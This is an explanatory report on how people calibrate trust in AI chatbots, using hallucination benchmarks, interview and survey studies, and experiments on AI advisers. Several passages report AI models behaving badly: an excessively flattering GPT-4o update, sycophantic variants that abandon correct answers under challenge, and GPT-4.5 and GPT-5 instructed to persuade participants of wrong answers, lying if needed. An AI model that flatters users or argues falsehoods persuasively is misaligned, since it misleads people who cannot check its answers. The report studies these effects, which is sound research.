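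Users need to know both a model's guessing rate and how many questions it gets right, because a low guessing rate alone doesn't make a model good. A chatbot that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the test. In contrast, according to *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, a news report from earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its competitors but also gave more wrong answers and said less often that it didn't know.

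The test measures knowledge stored in the model, so a chatbot that searches the web may make fewer mistakes in practice. If models saw the published questions during training, that seems not to have distorted the results much. Across 86 models, scores on those questions were on average within 0.2 points of scores on questions the firm keeps private.

### What users can find out

Anna could look up a model's guessing rate if she knew that the test existed and which model her medical chatbot used. She would probably not find a result for rashes, or for the chatbot as the company has set it up. The rate can also vary with the model's settings. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, and a person using an app may not know which setting it uses.

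Other relevant cues, such as the quality of the training data, are harder to obtain. Schlicker and colleagues mention that developers can make them available through model cards, which describe a system's purpose, data, tests and possible biases. Companies may withhold some of this information for legal reasons, including privacy rules and trade secret protection. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the methods companies use to give their chatbots a personality are also opaque, so a user can notice that a chatbot is warm without learning how it was made that way.

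Anna sees the chatbot's mistakes only in her own conversations, and only if she recognises them. The model's confidence in each answer would help her, but an ordinary chat window doesn't usually display it. Steyvers and colleagues could read it through the interfaces that companies offer to programmers.

### When a good cue goes out of date

A relevant cue can stop being relevant when the system changes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Even if a user had tested GPT-4o's frankness well in March, the results would have been poor evidence about the updated version.

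A brand's reputation can go out of date in the same way. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news report on Artificial Analysis, gives a hallucination rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Someone who concluded from that figure that Google's models guess would be badly wrong about Gemini 4 Argon, whose rate is 4%. Artificial Analysis revised its questions between the two results, so they are not strictly comparable, but the new questions are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

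Published scores can also change while the model stays the same. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, most models' overall scores fell, and the firm explained that the models had not become worse. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI raised some of its published results for Astra and continued to change others after the launch. A user relying on the launch-day figures could have been using numbers that OpenAI had since replaced.

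Personal experience has the same weakness. Suppose Ben returns to the medical chatbot and checks 40 of its answers over several months, finding two mistakes. The company then updates it, and he finds three mistakes in the next ten answers. His overall record is five mistakes in 50, or 10%, but the error rate since the update is 30%. Ten answers are too few to establish the new rate, but they are the only ones from the version he now uses. Ben can't separate them from the other 40 unless he knows when the update happened.

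## Which cues do people notice, and how do they weigh them?

In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues (2025) held 51 interviews with 65 people to learn why people judge the same kind of system differently. The interviews were about a virtual doctor, a medical chatbot built on a large language model. Some people did not trust it at all, some trusted it completely, and many trusted it only under certain conditions.

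### Why people disagree about a virtual doctor

Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues attribute this range to differences in people's standards, benchmarks, naive theories about the system, perceived risks and benefits, and ways of finding and interpreting cues. People also cared whether third parties had helped develop and test the system.

A benchmark here is whatever a person compares the system with. Interviewers for another study, *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), asked people whether they would recommend ChatGPT to a doctor who was unsure of a diagnosis. One participant preferred to rely on "a doctor who can observe and interact with me". No chatbot does well in that comparison, because none can physically examine a patient. Someone who lives two hours from the nearest doctor might instead compare the chatbot with a web search and think much better of it.

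A naive theory is a layperson's idea of how something works. Suppose Anna believes that a chatbot looks up each answer in a medical textbook, while Ben believes that it repeats whatever people have written online. The same fluent answer would reassure Anna and make Ben suspicious. One participant in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* would not recommend ChatGPT as it was, but might recommend a model trained specifically for medicine. It is reasonable to trust a specialised model more, though people may apply this theory less than they say. In research covered by PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, describing a chatbot as a specialised health tool did not make people trust it more than ChatGPT. Whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more, but that is a good cue only for people with good intuitions about medicine.

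How people test a system also determines which cues they get. Ben asks about a drug he knows well, so he can catch a mistake. Anna describes her own rash and can judge only whether the reply is clear and plausible.

The role of risks and benefits fits the TrAM less well, because they enter the model late, when a person decides whether to rely on a system. If they also affect how trustworthy the system seems, the stages are less separate than they are in the model. But people may have used "trust" for both their opinion of the virtual doctor and their willingness to use it.

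Interviews can reveal considerations that a questionnaire would have missed, and they show how widely people's views can differ. They can't show how common each view is among patients, whether a naive theory caused anyone's distrust, or whether people's judgments were accurate. Since 65 people took part in 51 interviews, some must have been interviewed together and could have influenced each other's answers. Three of the researchers, Nadine Schlicker, Martin Hirsch and Markus Langer, also helped to create the TrAM and used the interviews to elaborate it, so the good fit between the interviews and the model is not an independent test.

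Some personal characteristics may explain little of the disagreement. Denecke and Gabarron found no clear relationship between people's trust in chatbot advice and their age, gender, previous use of chatbots for medical advice or self-rated health literacy. They tested whether people with more health literacy trusted the advice more or less overall, not whether they were better at telling good advice from bad.

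### Estimating weights from judgements

People's explanations of their own judgements can be wrong, so researchers also use policy capturing. They have a person judge many cases in which the cues vary, then estimate how strongly the judgements follow each cue. The formula for Anna's ratings in the lens model equation comes from this method.

Suppose Anna rates four answers to the same question out of ten.

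| Answer | Anna's rating |
|---|---|
| Short, no source | 4 |
| Short, with a source | 5 |
| Long, no source | 7 |
| Long, with a source | 8 |

Extra length raises her rating by three points, and a source raises it by one. If she says that sources matter most to her, she is wrong about how she weighs the two cues, at least for these answers. A researcher can separate the two effects only because length and sources vary independently. If every long answer had a source and no short one did, the researcher couldn't tell which cue raised her ratings.

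### What physicians reward in a diagnosis

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, used a similar approach with physicians. They wrote nine clinical cases. For each case, six language models and three physicians (a senior specialist, a junior specialist and one from another field) questioned a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

Eleven other physicians explained in interviews how they judged the results. They treated the diagnosis as the core of the analysis, and one said that even the clearest line of questioning won't help if the diagnosis is wrong. Another 37 physicians then ranked the analyses and scored them on seven criteria. Xu and colleagues estimated how strongly each score was related to the ranking.

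| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability overall | 0.58 |
| Logical questioning of the patient | 0.44 |
| Correct diagnosis | 0.36 |
| Sound reasoning | 0.33 |
| Complete treatment plan | 0.26 |
| Complete diagnosis | 0.23 |
| Appropriate treatment | 0.18 |

Logical questioning seemed to count for more than a correct diagnosis (0.44 versus 0.36), contrary to what the interviewed physicians had said, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Clinical acceptability is also an overall judgment, so its weight probably includes some of the importance of a correct diagnosis. And analyses with correct diagnoses tended to have sound reasoning (the two scores correlated at 0.76), which makes their weights hard to separate.

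The physicians also had help they would lack in a clinic. The screen showed a reference diagnosis beside each analysis, and Xu and colleagues had rewritten the analyses in a uniform style, which removed most differences in fluency. The weights therefore measure how physicians value qualities they can check, and we can learn little from them about whether a busy doctor would notice that a fluent diagnosis was wrong.

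Xu and colleagues compared the physicians' opinions of the models with the models' scores on DiagnosisArena, which measures how often a model names the correct diagnosis for real cases. The physicians generally considered higher-scoring models more capable, though their opinions appeared to rise less with score among the top models. A flexible curve fitted the results almost perfectly, but the comparison included only six models, all now old.

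Some of the physicians' complaints were about things the test does not score. One model diagnosed tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. In a rare neurological case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right diagnosis but could not support it with coherent reasoning. Such a diagnosis gets full credit on a test with an answer key, but a doctor without the key can judge it only by the model's questions and reasoning, so it makes sense to weigh them heavily.

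### Do people know what they reward?

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people say they want from AI with what they reward in its answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. In each conversation they then had, up to four models answered the person's opening question, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100.

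People rated helpfulness and factuality most important, at about 90 out of 100 each. The survey did not ask about length, yet length was the measured feature most strongly associated with ratings. Among answers to the same question, each additional standard deviation of length went with a rating 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings went with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual. These are only associations, but when Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations in their experiment, longer ones raised people's confidence.

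Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality gave it more weight. They used a feature of the text to represent each quality, such as the number of figures and capitalised words for how factual and informative an answer was. On average, people's stated priorities hardly affected how much weight they gave these features. But people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on it.

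This makes it hard to conclude that people don't know what they want. Anna might care a great deal about factuality and still ignore figures and names, because an answer can be full of them without being factual. Some of the apparent lack of self-knowledge probably comes from counting figures and names instead of measuring factuality.

People seemed to know more about their preferences when they described them concretely. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. By contrast, people's stated reasons for preferring an answer were closely related to how they had rated it on the quality they named, but only weakly related to the measured features of the text. If Anna says she chose an answer because it was accurate, she may be truthfully reporting that it seemed accurate to her, without knowing that its length made it seem so.

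Older research on self-insight would broadly suggest this. Chen and colleagues describe people's knowledge of how they weigh cues as real but partial, and cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people explain their judgements using theories about what ought to have influenced them. Such an explanation is right if the theory is, but it is likely to be wrong when people wouldn't suspect the real influence, as may be the case with length.

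Estimating how one person weighs cues takes many judgements. Half of the people in PRISM had six conversations or fewer, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with those from the other half (0.02). Chen and colleagues could show that people differed in how much they valued length, but couldn't reliably estimate this for any one person. The ratings measured approval rather than trust, and none of the text features measured whether an answer was true.

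### A university logo on a familiar model

In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) applied the TrAM to a German university's chatbot for students and staff. It ran by default on GPT-4o, which also powered ChatGPT at the time. The university had mainly changed what users saw, without retraining the model. The interface carried the university's name and colours, and a warning about false information appeared only on the login page, whereas ChatGPT displayed one beneath the text box.

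Of the 526 people who answered the survey in spring 2025, 116 regularly used both chatbots and rated each on five-point scales.

| | University chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| False information noticed | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 |

The difference in privacy concerns had some basis in fact, because the university kept chats out of model training and processed them within the EU. But many users may not have known this. On a five-question test about the university's chatbot, 22% of these users got everything right and 15% got nothing right. The test covered, for example, whether the chatbot offered models trained by the university, which it did not.

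Their impression that the university's chatbot made fewer things up seems to have had no such basis. Hannig and colleagues asked both chatbots 50 questions that invite common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. With so few questions, that gap could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that the university's chatbot was worse, but it doesn't support the users' belief that it was better either. On another test, which measured how well the chatbots recognised false statements, the university's was slightly more accurate, at 72% against 70%.

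Hannig and colleagues suggest that the university's branding and the missing warning made people less alert to mistakes. But they did not vary either one, and other explanations are possible. People used the university's chatbot almost entirely for study or work, but used ChatGPT for private purposes as well. They may have remembered mistakes from that private use, although the survey asked them to consider only study or work. People who trusted the university more also trusted both chatbots more, even though the university had nothing to do with ChatGPT. This looks more like a general tendency to trust than an effect of the branding.

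People who regularly used only the university's chatbot did not report significantly more trust than people who regularly used only ChatGPT, though they still noticed less false information and had fewer privacy concerns. The difference in trust may appear mainly when people compare the two, but only 70 people used the university's chatbot alone, which may have been too few to detect a real difference.

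### A few answers against a large test

People who see a published test result usually also have their own experience of the system. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told people how accurate a model was and then let them watch it make predictions. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected people's trust. The stated accuracy mattered less once they had seen the model at work, so a few personal experiences could outweigh a much larger test.

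Suppose a company reports that its chatbot answered 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Ben checks ten answers and finds that eight are right. If his questions are like those in the test, he should combine the results:

(900 + 8) / (1,000 + 10) ≈ 89.9%.

His own experience should barely change the estimate. If he now believes the chatbot is right 80% of the time, he has ignored the test.

Ben would have a better reason to rely on his own experience if he had asked about rare drugs and the test had covered common illnesses. He might then count the whole test as only ten of his own questions, with nine answered correctly. His estimate would be (9 + 8) / 20, or 85%. People may therefore be right to give their own experience a lot of weight if they have good reason to think their questions are unusual. That choice is harder to defend if they haven't considered what the test covered.

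### After a mistake

People can give a single mistake more weight than the right answers around it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this tendency its best-known name. In five studies, people chose whether to tie their pay to forecasts by a statistical algorithm or by a human. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

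Schlicker and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people underestimate systems after seeing them fail. In the TrAM's terms, people detect a relevant cue and give it too much weight. Even if a person can learn from a mistake that a fixed algorithm would repeat, that would not justify choosing a human forecaster who is still less accurate overall.

People also consider what kind of mistake a system makes. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid. When the aid made mistakes on targets that were easy to see, people disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where they needed its help, and did worse overall. They seem to have assumed that anything that fails at an easy task must also fail at a hard one, which is a safer assumption about colleagues than about language models.

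Mistakes can also do more damage when they come early. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) kept an image classifier's accuracy the same but changed whether people saw its errors at the beginning or the end. Early errors gave people who knew the subject a bad first impression that continued to lower their trust. People who didn't know the subject tended to rely on the system too much because they could not recognise its errors. If a chatbot makes an early mistake about the drug Ben knows well, his trust may stay low, while Anna may rely too much on what it says about her rash. As long as the chatbot has not changed, one mistake in ten answers is equally good evidence of its reliability wherever it comes.

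People can also rate AI lower without having seen it fail. In a *Nature Medicine* study reported by the University of Würzburg, people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed an AI was involved, even when they could assume a doctor had used the AI to produce it. They were also less willing to follow the advice. This is also aversion, but it may need a different remedy, because showing people a better record cannot correct for a mistake they never saw.

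### Does flattery raise trust?

Experiments on flattery have produced mixed results, partly because they compare it with different things. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers, which affirmed their existing views, about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. People also trusted the sycophantic model more.

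*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, varied a chatbot's agreement and praise independently. People trusted a neutral chatbot more when it shifted towards their opinion. When the chatbot also complimented them, agreement made it seem less authentic and lowered their trust. Users might take agreement from a matter-of-fact chatbot as a sign that they are right, but suspect that a gushing one agrees with everybody.

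Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with an ordinary one given no such instructions. They tested how easily each version gave in by asking it factual questions and then repeatedly challenging its answers. The objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

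Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and another 198 used one to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less trustworthy than the ordinary one, and as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on trust, respect or satisfaction. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

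The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on one test, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one. People may have come to expect that much agreement, and so trust a chatbot less when it agrees less but only slightly more when it agrees more. This would also fit the 9% difference in the earlier study, if the answers it used for comparison were less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot's.

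Participants could notice that the objective version criticised their reasoning and didn't back down, but they had little way to judge its accuracy. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions that the participants never saw, and a discussion of the four-day week has no set of correct answers to check against. The low ratings therefore don't show that people dislike accuracy. Participants who used the objective version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions than those who used the ordinary version. They might have rated it differently if it had stopped them from making a mistake that they could recognise.

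## Do people learn from experience how far to rely on an AI system?

Someone who uses a chatbot every week could learn how reliable it is without looking up test results, but they would have to find out which of its answers were right, and people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people adjust to an AI adviser's record, and whether they still do so when nobody tells them the correct answers.

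### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and said how confident they were in each answer. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts, and many had surprising answers. For one question, participants had to say which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it also moves forward). In another, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and they had to say whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. Participants got about half of the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

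They then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered each one again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. Jones and colleagues assigned it an answer to each question and told it to persuade the participant, lying if that helped. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Participants had felt sure of their original answers to all four, though two were right and two were wrong. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer.

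Jones and colleagues counted a success whenever the participant ended up choosing the adviser's answer. They often call this trust, but in Mayer and colleagues' terms it is closer to reliance. A participant could also have switched because the adviser's argument was good.

### With the answers and without them

The 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after every conversation. Another 128 students, in Experiment 2, had the same conversations but never learned the answers. Each student's fifth question was one they had been very unsure about, and the adviser answered it correctly for about half of the students. The table shows the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer to it.

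| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students relied on the adviser more if it had always been right than if it had always been wrong. The middle group's 80% wasn't clearly different from either of the others. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference.

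The 61% seems to be partly a failure to learn, since these students had just seen the adviser get four questions in a row wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their first answer, but significantly more than that switched. These students also rated their likelihood of following the adviser in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, yet many of them followed it in the study.

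### Bare hints and learned cues

Experiment 3 assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not, because the students in the two earlier experiments had taken part at different times. It ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, because people who are unsure are easy to persuade. Since the student's answer to that question was correct, the adviser always argued for the wrong one. About half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from an AI assistant naming one answer as correct.

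| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The main result of the first two experiments held up. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong did at least as well as the one that had always been right, though its ten-point lead could easily be due to chance.

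People can learn how often the hints are right, even though a hint contains no argument and builds no rapport. This helps to explain what people learn when they get feedback on an adviser. They might come to trust it through conversation, because it explains things well or builds rapport, or they might simply learn that its recommendations tend to be right, much as people learn that dark clouds tend to bring rain. In the lens model, this second kind of learning is learning the validity of a cue.

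The adviser's record mattered for hints too. We can compare the effects using the odds of following the adviser (the number of people who did divided by the number who did not). With feedback, the odds were about 7.6 times as high for a perfect record as for a hopeless one in conversation, and 5.2 times as high for hints. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance, which fits the idea that people learned the cue's validity in both cases and that conversation was more persuasive whatever the record. But the evidence isn't conclusive. When Jones and colleagues measured how far students' confidence moved, the record mattered about twice as much in conversation as for hints (37 points versus 18), a difference that was only just statistically significant.

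The students who had learned that their adviser was good were also the ones who most often gave up a correct answer on its advice. The adviser had been right every time it had disagreed with them before, so in the TrAM's terms, their assessment on the last question was justified but inaccurate.

### Trust that starts high

In Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues, which used the newer GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with on the first question. After four right answers the figure was 90%, which was not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and rely on the AI more as it got answers right, but they conclude that trust in these systems "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained".

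The first half of that conclusion is well supported. Experiment 2 also supports it, because an adviser whose record nobody knew persuaded almost everyone. The second half is less certain, because a figure of 83% leaves little room to rise and the comparison was uneven. The adviser was usually arguing for the truth on the first question but only half the time on the last. Jones and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, which they had not planned in advance. Its baseline was 74%, the AI's success on the first question in the group where it was right half the time. By the last question, a perfect record had raised this to 90% and a mixed record had lowered it to 55%. On these figures, good results raised people's trust about as much as bad results lowered it.

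An older study of human advisers, Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), reported that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. It also found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, which is not how the students treated GPT-4.5.

### Human advisers gained less from being right

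Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online. Their adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions to persuade. Nobody told them which, but 94% of those advised by GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

| Adviser's record | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

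The AI's record made a large difference on the last question, but the human's record made no significant difference. This does not fit well with the idea that people simply learn how often a source is right, because a human who was right four times out of four was as valid a cue as the AI.

The human advisers' arguments may have undermined the effect. They often had to defend an answer they didn't understand, and even when that answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Someone who hears that and then learns that the adviser's answer was right may well attribute it to luck. Alternatively, people may expect a machine to behave consistently, and so treat its past as a better guide to its future. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

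People may also judge an AI's record more strictly than that of other software. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers made larger adjustments after poor forecasts from an AI than after equally poor ones from a traditional statistical model.

### Doubting the claim but not the adviser

People had some defence against false claims at first. On the first question in Experiments 1 and 2, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the people it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the last question, it was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

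The reason seems to be that people had felt confident about the first question but had been close to guessing on the last. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers had an advantage over false ones of about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the advantage came from people who were confidently right and kept their answer. It also appeared only in conversation. With bare hints, false answers did as well as true ones, so people may need to hear an argument before they can find its flaw.

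The AI's behavior may partly explain this result. Across the four experiments, the AI advisers abandoned their assigned position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, and in one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. GPT-5 never abandoned its position, but GPT-4.5 abandoned the wrong answer to the sourdough question more than half the time. However, the link between truth and confidence remained when Jones and colleagues excluded the conversations in which the AI abandoned its position.

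In the conversations without feedback in Experiment 3, false claims persuaded people only 48% of the time during the first four questions, compared with 81% for true ones. Yet people who had heard only false claims were just as ready to follow the adviser on the fifth question. They had doubted individual answers without becoming less willing to trust the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Anna might similarly dismiss a chatbot's odd remark about sunburn, a subject she knows, and then believe what it tells her about her rash.

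### Mistaken or misleading?

At the end of Experiment 1, students rated two explanations for any wrong answers the adviser had given: that it had made errors, and that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. Students whose adviser was always wrong rated them 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, and the two ratings were also almost identical in the other groups. The adviser was in fact following instructions to argue for wrong answers, and it could answer the questions correctly without them.

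The two faults call for different responses. An adviser that is ignorant about physics may still be good on other subjects, but one that someone has instructed to mislead could be right a hundred times and still be dangerous on the one question its operator cares about. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the students couldn't tell whether they were seeing a lack of ability or a lack of integrity.

They had little evidence, though. An adviser guessing between two answers would get four in a row wrong only about 6% of the time, so four straight errors hint at something other than ignorance. But an honest adviser that shared the usual misconceptions could also be wrong every time on questions with surprising answers.

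### Why earlier studies found learning without feedback

Two earlier studies of human advice found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without learning the correct answers. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's study, as Jones and colleagues describe it, people guessed the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US Constitution, and advisers offered an estimate and a range. A range of 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser doesn't know. Anyone who knows roughly when the United States began can also see that 1450 is far off and 1778 is plausible. A wrong answer to a question with two options is never that far off, and a chatbot can also explain away whatever seems implausible about it.

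Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, removed even those clues. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly flashed boxes contained more dots, then heard one of four recorded advisers say left or right. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. In both groups, the more accurate advisers had more influence. The group without feedback also tended to rate those advisers as more trustworthy, but the difference was too weak to be sure of.

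People can manage this by noticing how often an adviser agrees with them. If a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Pescetelli and Yeung adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 71% of the time. The better advisers would agree with them about 63% of the time and the worse ones about 54%. The difference is small, but each person heard each adviser about a hundred times. People can tell the advisers apart better if they give more weight to agreement when they feel sure of their own answer, and Pescetelli and Yeung think people do this.

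The same formula shows why Jones and colleagues' students couldn't learn this way. They were right about half of the first four questions, and when *a* is 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 whatever the adviser's accuracy, so every adviser, good or bad, agreed with them on two of the four. The students couldn't use their confidence to judge the advisers either, because the questions had been picked so that students were confidently right and confidently wrong equally often. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have blocked the kind of learning that Pescetelli and Yeung found.

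So the studies are compatible. People can learn how reliable an adviser is without feedback if their own opinions are more accurate than chance and they have enough encounters with the adviser. Ben is in that position when he asks about drugs he knows. Anna is closer to the students' position when she asks about an unfamiliar rash, and most people who ask a chatbot for medical advice probably are too.

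Agreement can also mislead people when they and the adviser make the same mistakes. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, one adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, because it tended to repeat their errors. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. Without feedback, people's trust ratings depended on how often the adviser agreed with them, not on how accurate it was. When participants received feedback, accuracy mattered most, though agreement still had some effect.

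*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which people chose their adviser. Given a choice between an accurate adviser and an agreeable one, people who had feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, people's preferences varied widely. A chatbot that adopts its user's opinions would have the same advantage as the agreeable adviser.

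### How far the experiments reach

Everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without it rests only on students at one American university talking to one model. Nobody earned anything for being right, and a wrong answer about which way a balloon moves had few consequences. The model was also instructed to persuade and never to change sides, whereas an ordinary chatbot makes most of its mistakes unintentionally and can express uncertainty.

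The advisers also differed from each other much more than most chatbots people might choose between. Five rounds of perfect feedback are enough to identify an adviser that is always wrong, but not enough to reliably distinguish a good chatbot from a mediocre one, just as Ben's ten answers weren't. A chatbot with a 20% error rate would get through five questions without a mistake about a third of the time.

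Jones and colleagues also tested only perfect feedback and no feedback, while real feedback usually falls somewhere in between. For example, when a rash fades or a friend contradicts the chatbot, the user has to decide what that proves about the chatbot's advice.

### What users say about hallucinations

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, about their everyday experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% had noticed hallucinations (plausible but false statements by the model) themselves, and another 14% weren't sure. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one.

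Ryser and colleagues interpret this as calibration, meaning that people became more careful where mistakes would matter but didn't reject the technology. Many responses fit that interpretation. A quarter of participants said they decided whether to check an answer by how much depended on it, and some trusted ChatGPT fully for trivial questions but not for university essays. But the survey didn't measure how accurate ChatGPT's answers to these people were, so it can't show that anyone's trust was at the right level. Someone whose trust didn't change may always have been sceptical or may have ignored the warning.

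People may also overstate how much they check. In the survey, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's output and only 11% said they never did. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Some of their own participants contradicted themselves, claiming to verify everything but accepting ChatGPT's summaries without checking them against the original.

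The survey itself gave participants feedback by showing them a hallucination, and some who hadn't known about the problem immediately lost trust. One who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." This participant had presumably met such mistakes before without knowing it.

### Weeks and years of use

Few studies follow people for longer than a single session. Records of real conversations are a limited substitute for longer studies because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they contain what users say next but mostly leave out what users believe and later decide.

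First impressions seem to last for a while. In Nourani, King and Ragan's experiment on early and late errors, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), 21 of the 28 knowledgeable participants who saw the correct answers first said that their trust began high and then fell. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed 51 gig drivers who used an AI tool to plan their working hours on seven days over two weeks. Their trust depended both on how accurate the tool seemed at first and on what happened afterwards. Drivers get better feedback than most chatbot users because they know what they earned, though not what they would have earned by working other hours.

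*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 Eindhoven doctoral thesis, combines interviews with several laboratory experiments, one of which ran for four sessions over two weeks. It found that early experiences can anchor how much people rely on a system, so that when its performance changes, they rely on it too much or too little for a time. Trust and reliance also developed differently over time. As people became familiar with a system, they grew more tolerant of its errors, which, according to the thesis, may not always be appropriate. Zhang's University of Munich thesis likewise found that people were especially prone to over-rely on AI recommendations after repeated interactions and when decisions were difficult.

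The users with the longest experience were logistics planners, some of whom had worked with the same AI planning system since its introduction several years earlier. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, based on interviews with them, reports that they came to trust the system even though they could clearly describe its faults. They presumably had chances to see how its plans turned out, which chatbot users often don't. Inconsistency, including frequent changes the developers meant to improve the system, disrupted their trust.

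## How do labels, experts and other users shape the judgement?

People who can't judge a chatbot's quality from experience can still find out what others think of it. In the TrAM, anyone who judges a system may produce evidence for the next person, such as a test report, a certificate, a manager's email or an app store review. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues because they result from someone else's assessment. Primary cues, such as a chatbot's answers, come from the system itself.

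The same fact can be a primary or a secondary cue, depending on how people learn it. A certifier that runs its own accuracy test gets a primary cue. If it takes the figure from the developer's report instead, it gets a secondary cue and sees only the figures the developer chose to include.

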